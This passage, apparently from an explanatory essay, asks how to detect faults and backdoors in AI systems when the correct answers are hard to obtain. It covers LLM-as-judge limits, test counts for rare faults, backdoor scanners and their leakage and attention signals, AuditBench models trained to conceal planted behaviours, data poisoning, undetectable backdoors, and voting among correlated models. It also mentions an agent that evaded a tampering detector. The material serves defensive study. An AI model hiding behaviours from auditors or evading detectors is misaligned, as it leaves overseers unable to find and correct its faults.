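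High agreement with the truth is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful. Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which a yes-or-no classifier judges several better classifiers, each of which is right wherever the judge is right. The better classifiers disagree with the judge only where it is wrong, so the more of its errors a classifier corrects, the lower the judge scores it. A company that used its corrupted assistant to compare candidate repairs could rank the best repair last.

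In tests on two standard benchmarks, the possible saving was less than a factor of two, often much less, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. This limit does not apply if the judge is substantially more accurate than the model it judges. A judge that makes half as many errors could in principle save a factor of four. A judge may be this much more accurate when answers are easier to check than to produce, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. A model judging tax answers might be accurate enough if it can look up the statute, but it would then rely on another outside reference.

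*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) later applied the same mathematics to planning studies. If a study would need n* human ratings without a judge, using a judge can never reduce that number below n*(1 − ρ²). For example, if n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, the minimum is 60. With 2,000 judge ratings the study needs 65 human ratings, so further judge ratings could save at most five more human ratings. Having people rate more of the kinds of answer on which the judge is less reliable also helps, but in Kim's examples this saved at most 12.9% compared with sampling evenly.

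Adding more judges, or more labels from them, is a poor substitute for trusted labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 models was worth only about two independent votes. *The RAT* (2026) started with 200 human-labelled samples and concluded that even large numbers of labels from an error-prone judge could not replace modest amounts of human labelling. Correcting for a guessed bias can also make results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges' preference for long answers. On a dataset where the better answers really were longer, the share of the top two answers that the method found fell from 0.58 to 0.52 after the correction.

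### How many tests a rare fault takes

Measuring overall accuracy is much easier than finding a rare fault. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires roughly 3/p tests.

| Share of cases affected | Tests needed | Adviser's time at 20 minutes a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 100 hours |
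| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 1 million hours |

The first row is a reasonable project for the tax company. The last would occupy one adviser for more than 500 years.

The same arithmetic limits the log(m) result. If two candidate versions of the assistant differ on only 1% of questions, the company needs 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding even one question where they differ. A few checks are enough only when the candidates differ on many questions. Meister and Valiant use a similar example to explain why they promise nearly all the answers rather than all of them. If the reviews are consistent with every answer being "yes" except for up to nine unknown ones, the learner cannot find the exceptions without checking a number of answers proportional to n.

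Testers can also sample by topic instead of at random. If the assistant gets every inheritance question wrong and these make up 1% of its work, an adviser who tries five questions on each topic will find the fault immediately. This works when the fault is concentrated in a category the tester thought to check. Missing a rare accidental fault is also often tolerable. If an assistant answers two million questions a year, a one-in-a-million fault would cause about two wrong answers, and a company might reasonably accept that unless those two were very costly.

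### Samples that mislead

The guarantees depend on where the trusted cases come from. In the semi-verified model, those cases come from the same source as the cases that matter. If the tax company takes its sample from professional exams, 299 correct answers give no bound on the error rate for real clients, who leave out facts and misuse terms. A sample can also stop being representative as the law changes.

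A backdoor can defeat random testing. In the formula, p is the fraction of cases in the test pool that show the fault. If the backdoor's trigger never occurs in that pool, p is zero and no number of tests will find the fault. The trigger's rarity does not limit the harm either, because an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every question.

The sample may have a higher error rate than the assistant. Suppose 2% of the answers in a sample of 500 are wrong, and the assistant has a fault that affects 1% of cases. If the errors fall on different cases, the company will see about 15 disagreements, ten of them due to the sample. Retraining the assistant to match the sample would introduce more errors than it removed. Some samples are also less independent than they look. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test set of 54 items. Human experts scored 15, and a model calibrated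 against those experts labelled the other 39, so agreement with the set is largely agreement with another model.

The company could have a second adviser recheck the 15 disagreements, which would take only about five hours. This would expose most of the sample's errors, but not those the assistant shares. If the first adviser and the assistant both took the incorrect allowance of 12,000 from the same popular guide, they would agree, so the second adviser would not recheck the case.

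## The view that corruption leaves traces inside the system

A system with a backdoor can pass any number of random tests if none of them contains the trigger. But the fault is still in the weights, and the examples that taught it were in the training data. Supporters of inspection therefore argue that a corrupted system differs internally from a healthy one, and that an inspector who knows what such differences look like can find faults without knowing the correct answers. For example, the tax company might notice that one odd phrase makes its assistant ignore the rest of the question, and could find that suspicious without looking up any allowances.

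### Anomalies in the training data

The simplest kind of inspection is to look for training examples that are unlike the others. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) train a network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. They track how closely each rebuilt record matches the original during the early rounds of training. The match tends to change in unusual ways for bad records, and the method deletes every record that shows an unusual pattern. It doesn't need an estimate of how much of the data is bad. Across eight detection models and ten datasets, this cleaning raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

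The method assumes that unusual records are harmful instead of checking them against known answers. Masakuna and colleagues accept that a rare record may occasionally be useful, but they treat all rare records as noise. That is reasonable for a program that looks for intruders on a network. If applied to the tax assistant, the method could delete the correct rules for an unusual trade and keep a wrong allowance of 12,000 that appears in thousands of documents.

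Errors that follow a pattern are harder to clean than random ones, and they seem to be common. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables. For 91% of the columns with gaps, they could use the other columns to predict with high accuracy which entries were missing. They then built SAVAGE, a program that searches for the plausible pattern of errors that most damages a model.

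The measure of damage was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. In one comparison, the worst of 100 random corruptions left the AUC at 0.85, even when it affected half of the data. The pattern SAVAGE found reduced the AUC to 0.58 by corrupting only 10% of the data.

Cleaning the data first did not solve the problem. When SAVAGE removed fewer than 10% of the entries in a single column, the AUC fell by more than 0.05 with most cleaning methods. Wrong labels and selectively omitted records did more harm. On an income dataset, corrupting 15% of the data in either way lowered the AUC below 0.6 with every method tested.

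These methods fail because they repair bad entries using the remaining ones, which helps only if the bad entries come from similar cases. In one diabetes dataset, SAVAGE removed values only for patients who had the disease, had no family history of it and had been pregnant at most twice. A typical value used to fill those gaps comes largely from people unlike them. A tax company would have the same problem if self-employed clients with unusual deductions tended to leave a field blank. If the company filled the field with the average client's figure, the records would look complete and the filled-in values would not stand out.

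SAVAGE needs correct test answers to find the worst-case patterns of corruption. Accidental errors will usually do less damage, because they are not chosen to do the most. However, the patterns earlier researchers designed by hand were much too mild a test. With 30% of the diabetes data affected, the model scored 0.87 under those patterns, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and 0.36 under the pattern from SAVAGE.

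### Counting wrong labels without clean ones

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim that seems to directly contradict the pessimistic view. Its method uses a trained model and its training data to estimate which labels are wrong and how many, without any trusted labels.

A model that trains for long enough learns its wrong labels along with the right ones, so comparing its predictions with the labels shows almost nothing. In one test, 58.4% of the labels were wrong but only 1.9% of the model's predictions disagreed with them. Li and colleagues look instead at the gradient g of each example, the list of changes that training on that example would make to the weights. Once the model has learned a label, the gradient is small, but the way it is spread over the weights still carries information. They therefore remove its overall size:

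q = |g| / (sum of all the entries of |g|)

The method next averages q over all examples with the same label. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog". The picture activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, but the correction for dogs passes back through the network, so q resembles neither the average cat nor the average dog. If the label is changed to "cat", q fits the cat average well. The method flags an example when swapping its label for the closest alternative improves the fit, and it estimates the error rate as the share of examples flagged.

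On 22 sets of images with wrong labels, the method scored a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one about 95% of the time. On one set of human labels, after the model had learned nearly all of the wrong labels, the method flagged 72% of them, and 97% of its flags were correct. The estimated error rates were less reliable, as these results for one type of model show.

| Image labels | Actually wrong | Estimate after 2 passes through the data | Estimate after 40 passes |
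|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, clean | 0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 10 classes, careless human labels | 39.4% | 38.8% | 28.9% |
| 10 classes, random errors | 58.4% | 59.2% | 54.8% |
| 100 classes, clean | 0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 classes, human labels | 41.3% | 40.3% | 19.2% |
| 101 dishes, labels from the web | 19.2% | 36.1% | 13.1% |

Early in training, the method can mistake a correct label that the model has not yet learned for an error. Later, it misses many errors that the model has learned. Li and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy on its training labels shows which problem is more likely. The method did much worse on text. It ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one only 72% of the time, and on most tests with about 40% wrong labels, its final estimate of that share was between 1% and 12%.

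The class averages take the place of ground truth, which works as long as the correct examples are the largest group under each label. When 58% of the labels in ten classes are wrong at random, about 42% of the pictures labelled "cat" are still cats and each other class supplies only about 6%, so the average is still recognisably that of a cat.

Li and colleagues also tested a case in which 40% of cats were labeled "dog" and 40% of dogs were labeled "cat", with similar confusions in some other classes. The method still separated right from wrong labels almost perfectly. But if the share for cats and dogs were 60%, swapping the two labels throughout the dataset would produce the 40% case again. Since the method doesn't use the meaning of the labels, it should flag the 40% that are correct and propose changing them. This is a smaller version of the mirror-world argument. The method needs no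 clean labels, but it needs the right answer to be more common than any one consistent mistake, and its user can't confirm that from the labels.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

The owner of a model may not have its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files to look for backdoors in language models, without being given the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signals the scanner uses.

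One trace of a backdoor is a change in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each piece of text influences the processing of the others. When the backdoor's trigger appears in a question, the pieces of the trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the question attends little to them. The model's output also becomes more predictable, especially when the backdoor always produces the same sentence.

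Backdoored models also tend to leak the poisoned data they were trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models often output whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, and reproduced them more closely than clean examples.

The remaining signal is that a partial or altered version of a trigger often works too. In the smallest model tested, a single piece of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful responses. An inspector therefore doesn't always need to recover the exact phrase.

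The scanner first has the model generate 510 pieces of text under different settings and looks for recurring fragments. It scores each fragment by how strongly the fragment disturbs the model's attention and output. Finally, it adds the ten highest-scoring fragments to ordinary questions and measures how much the answers change.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they corrupted themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five fixed-sentence cases it missed, the candidates barely changed the answers, so a lower threshold would not have helped.

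Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a scanner would have about a one in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on them. The false-alarm rate matters because most models that people scan are probably clean. In a library of 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms and find about nine of the ten backdoored models. A false alarm takes fairly little work to investigate, since the scanner supplies a suspected trigger that a person can test.

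The scanner still relies partly on outside references. It uses CodeQL, a program that recognises known security flaws, to decide whether a candidate trigger makes a model write insecure code. Detecting a trigger that made the tax assistant overstate allowances by 5% would presumably require a similar checker for tax answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could design other scoring functions, but designing one requires knowing what kind of damage to look for.

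Microsoft also says that the scanner cannot examine a model available only through an online service, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The tests covered only models of up to 14 billion weights, and the triggers were mainly fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more exclusively to its exact trigger.

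Triggers that depend on meaning have been harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage signal on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The test covered the sampling idea and not the full scanner, but the scanner relies on leakage to find its candidates. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". Their tools succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

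Even a reliable trace may not be the cause of the fault. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Patterns in the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. An inspector who found such a pattern would know that something was wrong but would not yet know what to change.

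### Audits by investigators

Auditors look for a wider range of faults than scanners do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 language models for measuring how well audits work. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring a country. The researchers also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

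The investigator was an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the suspect model and use one extra tool at a time, and it finished each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the audit 16 times for each model and tool.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, without examining the suspect's internal activity. Tools that read or altered that activity helped less. On the group of models where they worked best, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One such tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%.

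Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator underused them, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. These failures are a problem for the view that corruption leaves readable traces, although a better investigator might do more with the same traces. For now, asking more varied questions seems to be a better way to find this sort of fault than looking inside the system.

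The success rates are also generous in some respects. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour and the investigator knows to look for one, so the results do not show how often it would wrongly flag a healthy model. Most people would also recognise the planted behaviours as faults on seeing them. But an investigator who learned that the tax assistant gives an allowance as 12,000 would have no reason to report it as a fault.

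Other researchers have tried using the suspect model itself to find the corruption. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way of training a poisoned model to state its own triggers. Anyone can test such a statement by typing in the trigger, so it doesn't have to be taken on trust. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with backdoors in three models of 671 billion weights each, and gave entrants the complete weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon lists automated questioning with a wide range of prompts among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

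### How little bad data a backdoor needs

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model at every model size they tested. Larger models train on more data, so the same number of bad documents makes up a smaller share of it, and inspectors can't count on that share being noticeable.

In a collection of a billion documents, 250 corrupted ones make up one in four million. A person reading documents at random would need to read about 12 million for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and would then have to recognise it. A filter for unusual documents may do better, but if it wrongly flagged just one clean document in 10,000, it would produce 100,000 false alarms.

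The result is less discouraging for people who inspect the finished model. If a model learns a backdoor from so few examples, those examples must affect it strongly, which fits the leakage that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed. But they planted their backdoors during fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. It is unclear whether 250 documents from the original training data would leak as readily.

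### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors leave no trace that anyone could find in practice. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier that works well, but the company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can make the classifier approve an application it would otherwise reject by altering the application very slightly.

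Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. A program with unlimited time might succeed, just as it could break the encryption that protects online banking.

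Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of this guarantee. The black-box version applies to any classifier. An inspector who can submit inputs and see the outputs cannot find even one input on which the corrupted classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, which much of the internet also relies on.

In the white-box version, the inspector has the complete weights and the training data and still cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. This is a far stronger guarantee, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It also relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and it does not show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

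The theorem also assumes a malicious trainer. In the white-box case, the trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that training requires. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. The proof is therefore compatible with Microsoft's results, which concern backdoors learned from poisoned data.

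Faults of this kind should almost never arise by accident, because they depend on a secret key and on random numbers that someone chose to match it. A mistyped allowance or a faulty rating button would be very unlikely to produce either. An accidental fault may still be hard to find, but not because of the theorem. The result therefore matters little to a company that trained its own assistant and suspects a bad batch of data. It matters more to a company that bought its assistant from a supplier it does not trust, because even a perfect inspection report could not rule out a backdoor.

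That company would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers used in training and require a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training on them, although such proofs still take a lot of computation to produce. It could also add random noise to each input to disrupt the small changes that activate the backdoor. The noise works only if the company knows roughly how large those changes are, and too much of it would make the answers to ordinary inputs less accurate.

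### What calibrates an inspection tool

An inspection tool needs a threshold for deciding what counts as a fault, and its users need to know how often it is wrong. Researchers set the threshold and measure the error rate using cases where they already know the answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues knew which models they had poisoned. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 models whose hidden behaviours they knew, and Li and colleagues used the true labels to score their method.

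Inspection therefore still depends on known answers, but the inspector needs to know which test models have faults, not what the tax law says. Anyone who plants a fault knows where it is. The tax company could teach a copy of its assistant ten false allowances and see whether a tool finds them, even if it did not know whether the other allowances were right. This is much cheaper than having an adviser check thousands of answers, and it is probably the best argument for inspection.

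However, real faults may not resemble the planted ones. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. When the models had learned from example conversations, the same tool was only modestly better than ordinary questioning, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used a stronger method to train the models not to admit the behaviour. If success depends this much on how a fault is planted, a success rate on planted faults is weak evidence about faults from an unknown source. A deliberate attacker can make faults even harder to detect, as the agent that learned to evade Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector did.

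Suppose the tax company thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a backdoor, and a scan finds nothing. If the scanner detects 88% of such backdoors, as it did in Microsoft's fixed-sentence tests, the chance falls to about 1.3%. If it detects only 20% of the kind the assistant might have, the chance is still about 8%. The company has no direct way to find out which detection rate applies.

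Planted faults are also usually exceptions in an otherwise sound system, so a tool can compare them with the rest of it. An error that runs through all the training data offers no such contrast, because the assistant learned it the same way it learned the correct answers. An inspector might find where the weights store the wrong allowance and see nothing unusual there.

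## The view that independent copies can outvote a corrupted one

A wrong allowance from one assistant may look normal on its own but stand out beside other systems' answers. If the tax company's assistant gives 12,000 and two others give 10,000, the company can go with the majority without consulting the statute or inspecting any of the models. Engineers call this redundancy, the use of several systems so that one can expose or outvote another's error. It works well when the systems fail independently, so most of the dispute is about how independent they are.

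### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The basic theory comes from von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures on building reliable computers from parts that sometimes malfunction. His simplest scheme gives the same input to several identical machines and accepts the result most of them produce.

Suppose three systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. The majority is therefore wrong only 2.8% of the time. With five such systems, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. In general, if three independent systems each have an error rate of η, their majority has an error rate of 3η² − 2η³.

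This assumes that whatever counts the votes never fails. If the counter gives the wrong result with probability ε, the error rate becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A vote counter that fails 1% of the time raises the vote's error rate from 2.8% to 3.7%. Once the counter fails at least one time in six, voting no longer helps, whatever the copies' own error rate. A company's vote counter is a simple program that should rarely fail by accident, but it would be an obvious target for an attacker.

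Voting also increases the error rate when each system is wrong more than half the time. If three independent systems are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

A system that runs for a long time needs repeated votes because errors keep accumulating. A memory cell that flips by mistake in 1% of steps holds the right value only 57% of the time after 100 steps. As Gács (1986) puts it, stored information decays and "must be actively maintained". Von Neumann's remedy was to keep many copies and repeatedly replace them with the results of votes among them. The tax company could similarly compare all its offices' weights files every night and replace any file that differs from most of the others. A tampered copy would then last a day at most. But if a bad update had already reached most offices, the same procedure would overwrite the remaining good copies.

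Von Neumann assumed that parts fail independently, although he called dependent failures "a good deal more realistic". His design depends heavily on this assumption. When one voting part sends its output down three wires, the three signals always match, so a later vote among them would compare a signal with itself. He therefore shuffled the wires between votes to mix signals from different sources.

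His identical machines could correct one another because they misfired at random. Three copies of the same weights can also correct one another if a disk error damages one of them. But every copy has learned the same things, so if one is wrong on 10% of questions, all three are wrong on the same 10%, and so is the majority vote.

### When the voters must agree among themselves

If an honest reader sees every vote, it takes 2m + 1 systems to tolerate m faulty ones, as with the corrupt reward readings earlier. It takes more if there is no such reader and the systems have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, because a faulty system can send different messages to the others.

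*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

Three generals cannot do this if one may be a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack", and the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander is the traitor and sent them different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, and since the commander may be loyal, he has to attack. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who receives "retreat" has to retreat whatever the first one tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant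 attack and the other retreat.

If one of four generals is a traitor, the other three can still agree on what to do. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of his three reports. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the two loyal lieutenants each have two true reports and one false one, so they follow his order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

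Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating m traitors generally takes at least 3m + 1 generals. If 3m were enough, three generals could use the same method by each playing the parts of m generals. One traitor among the three would control only m parts, so the method would succeed. But three generals cannot tolerate a traitor, so 3m cannot be enough. Tolerating two faulty members therefore takes seven members, whereas five are enough if an honest reader sees all the votes.

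The larger number applies when a traitor can misreport messages. If the generals can sign their orders in a way that nobody can forge, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors. Tax offices that have to agree on one version of the assistant without a head office could use digital signatures.

The theorem guarantees that loyal lieutenants agree, but not that they are right. If a loyal commander misjudges the enemy and sends a bad order, every loyal lieutenant obeys it. Honest systems also make mistakes, which reduces the safety margin. Suppose two of five systems are corrupted and always answer yes-or-no questions wrongly, while the other three are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. A mistake by any of those three produces a wrong majority, which happens on 27% of questions. The company would get fewer wrong answers by using any one of the honest systems alone, but it doesn't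 know which systems are honest.

Both counts also depend on the assumed limit m. If one cause, such as a bad update, can affect every system at once, no number of extra copies is enough.

### What shared errors do to a vote

Correlated errors are errors that several systems make on the same cases. Suppose each of N systems is wrong with probability p, and let r be the correlation between any two systems' errors. When r is 0, the errors are independent, and when r is 1, all the systems are wrong whenever one is.

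Score each system 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The average score is the share of systems that are wrong. Its variance is the sum of the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

If the systems' errors were independent, the variance of their average would be p(1 − p)/N, where p is each system's chance of error. When the errors of any two systems have correlation r, N systems reduce the variance only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones would. Fifteen systems with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 15/8 independent systems, or fewer than two. Adding more systems can't raise this number above 1/r.

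| Correlation r | Worth of 3 systems | Worth of 15 systems | Worth of 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

This fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that a panel of 32 AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. The formula would give that result if r were 0.48.

The variance alone doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose, for example, that three systems rely on the same guide, which misleads all of them on 5% of questions. On the rest, each errs independently, often enough that its total error rate is 10%. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.47, and the majority is wrong on 5.8% of questions, compared with 2.8% if all their errors were independent. With a thousand such systems, the majority would still be wrong on 5%, because voting removes only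 the errors that the systems don't share.

Two recent papers derive a similar limit from a more general model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, suppose that each system's vote depends on a hidden score, part of which is common to all the systems. For systems with accuracy a, the error rate of a very large majority approaches

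Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is usually larger than r for the same set of votes. If each system is 90% accurate and ρ is 0.6, the error rate never falls below about 5%. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) obtain the same limit for the best possible way of combining the votes, so under this model no weighting of them gives a lower error rate.

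### How often language models fail together

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether evidence supports a claim, a mathematical solution is correct, a program works, or an answer is true. They also asked each model the same questions repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. These repeated votes had a median hidden correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three of them barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions.

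Models from different families (separate lines of development) did better but were far from independent. Among those with public weights, the average hidden correlation was about 0.6. Li and Hai could not estimate this correlation for models that approved or rejected nearly everything.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger comparison, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they agreed on average 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

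Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two people who had never met would pick the same tempting option fairly often. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so it can't be used as the r in the variance formula. It still matters for voting, because a wrong answer wins more easily when the mistaken systems agree on it.

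Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Comparing the two models' answers would have exposed almost none of those errors.

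Legal questions are closer to the tax company's problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The most accurate model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help.

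That conclusion is too strong for an owner without a benchmark. The average model was right on only 74.6% of the questions, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Knowing which model was best required the answer key. A company without the key would gain almost ten percentage points on average by voting instead of picking a model at random.

The gain was still far smaller than it would have been if the systems had erred independently. A majority of 15 independent systems with the same average accuracy would have been wrong on about 2% of the questions, whereas the actual vote was wrong on 15.7%.

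Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and they infer that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Among strong systems of similar quality, voting may add almost nothing. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small language models judge whether answers were correct by comparing them with a reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three 89.61%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

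Debate made the judges less accurate. One model was right 87.81% of the time alone, but 87.04% of the time after three copies of it had debated. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong verdict can persuade a judge that had been right. Discussion also makes the votes less independent, so a company that wants to decide by vote should probably collect the systems' answers before they see one another's.

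### Why the errors are shared

Programs written separately can still have correlated errors. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Each version ran on a million random inputs and, on average, failed on fewer than one in a thousand. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one version to fail, about ten times as many as if the failures had been independent, and two inputs caused eight versions to fail.

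The students shared no code, but some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different programmers tended to make mistakes on the same ones. Something similar may help explain why accurate language models share more errors. Once they have learned the easy material, most of what remains is difficult or misleading for all of them.

The experiment supports voting, though it is sometimes used as an argument against redundancy. Based on the counts of shared failures, a vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold, so the experiment does refute the most optimistic calculations.

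Language models share further errors because they learn from much of the same text. If a popular guide prints 12,000, every developer who collects public web pages may train on the mistake. Similar training methods can also lead different models to the same errors, such as favoring agreeable answers after training on user ratings. Kim and colleagues found associations with company and design, but these don't show how much shared text and similar training methods each contribute.

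A vote among models cannot supply information that none of them has, and the resulting failures look much the same as shared errors. In the Colombian test, some of the questions that almost every model missed depended on a document that the models had not received or on a recent court ruling.

Models also learn from one another's output, which can pass errors between systems that looked separate. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, student models picked up misaligned behaviour from numbers generated by a teacher model, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

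Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why the effect depends on a shared or closely matched starting model. If teacher and student begin with identical weights, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards what the teacher learned, or at least not away from it. They demonstrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student trained on images of random noise to copy teacher outputs unrelated to digits learned to identify more than half of the digits, but a student with different starting weights did not.

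A second assistant could acquire a fault from the first if the tax company builds it from the same starting model and trains it on text the first one wrote. Using a different starting model removes much of this risk, but any model can still learn ordinary mistakes in that text.

### Choosing systems that differ

A supporter of redundancy can reply that these experiments mostly used whatever models were available, and that an owner can choose systems that differ from each other. The tax company could buy assistants from separate developers, train one only on statutes and another on past cases, and avoid using one assistant's output to train another.

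Turkmen and colleagues offer a method for choosing the models on a committee. They prove that if errors are independent, the best committee of a given size consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, a less accurate model may be a better addition because its answers add more information to what the existing members provide. Their method repeatedly adds the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, it gave better results than choosing the most accurate models.

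In one of their examples, a committee of models from several families with an average accuracy of 72% answered a question about nerve cells correctly. A committee of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got it wrong because almost all its members made the same mistake. This is only one question, picked to show how the more accurate committee can do worse.

The owner can also change how many votes a decision takes. If wrongly approving a tax deduction costs much more than wrongly refusing one, the company might require four votes out of five to approve it, instead of three. In Li and Hai's experiment, setting the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error was reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50. Taking correlations into account reduced it further, to 50.77, so most of the improvement came from considering the harm of each error.

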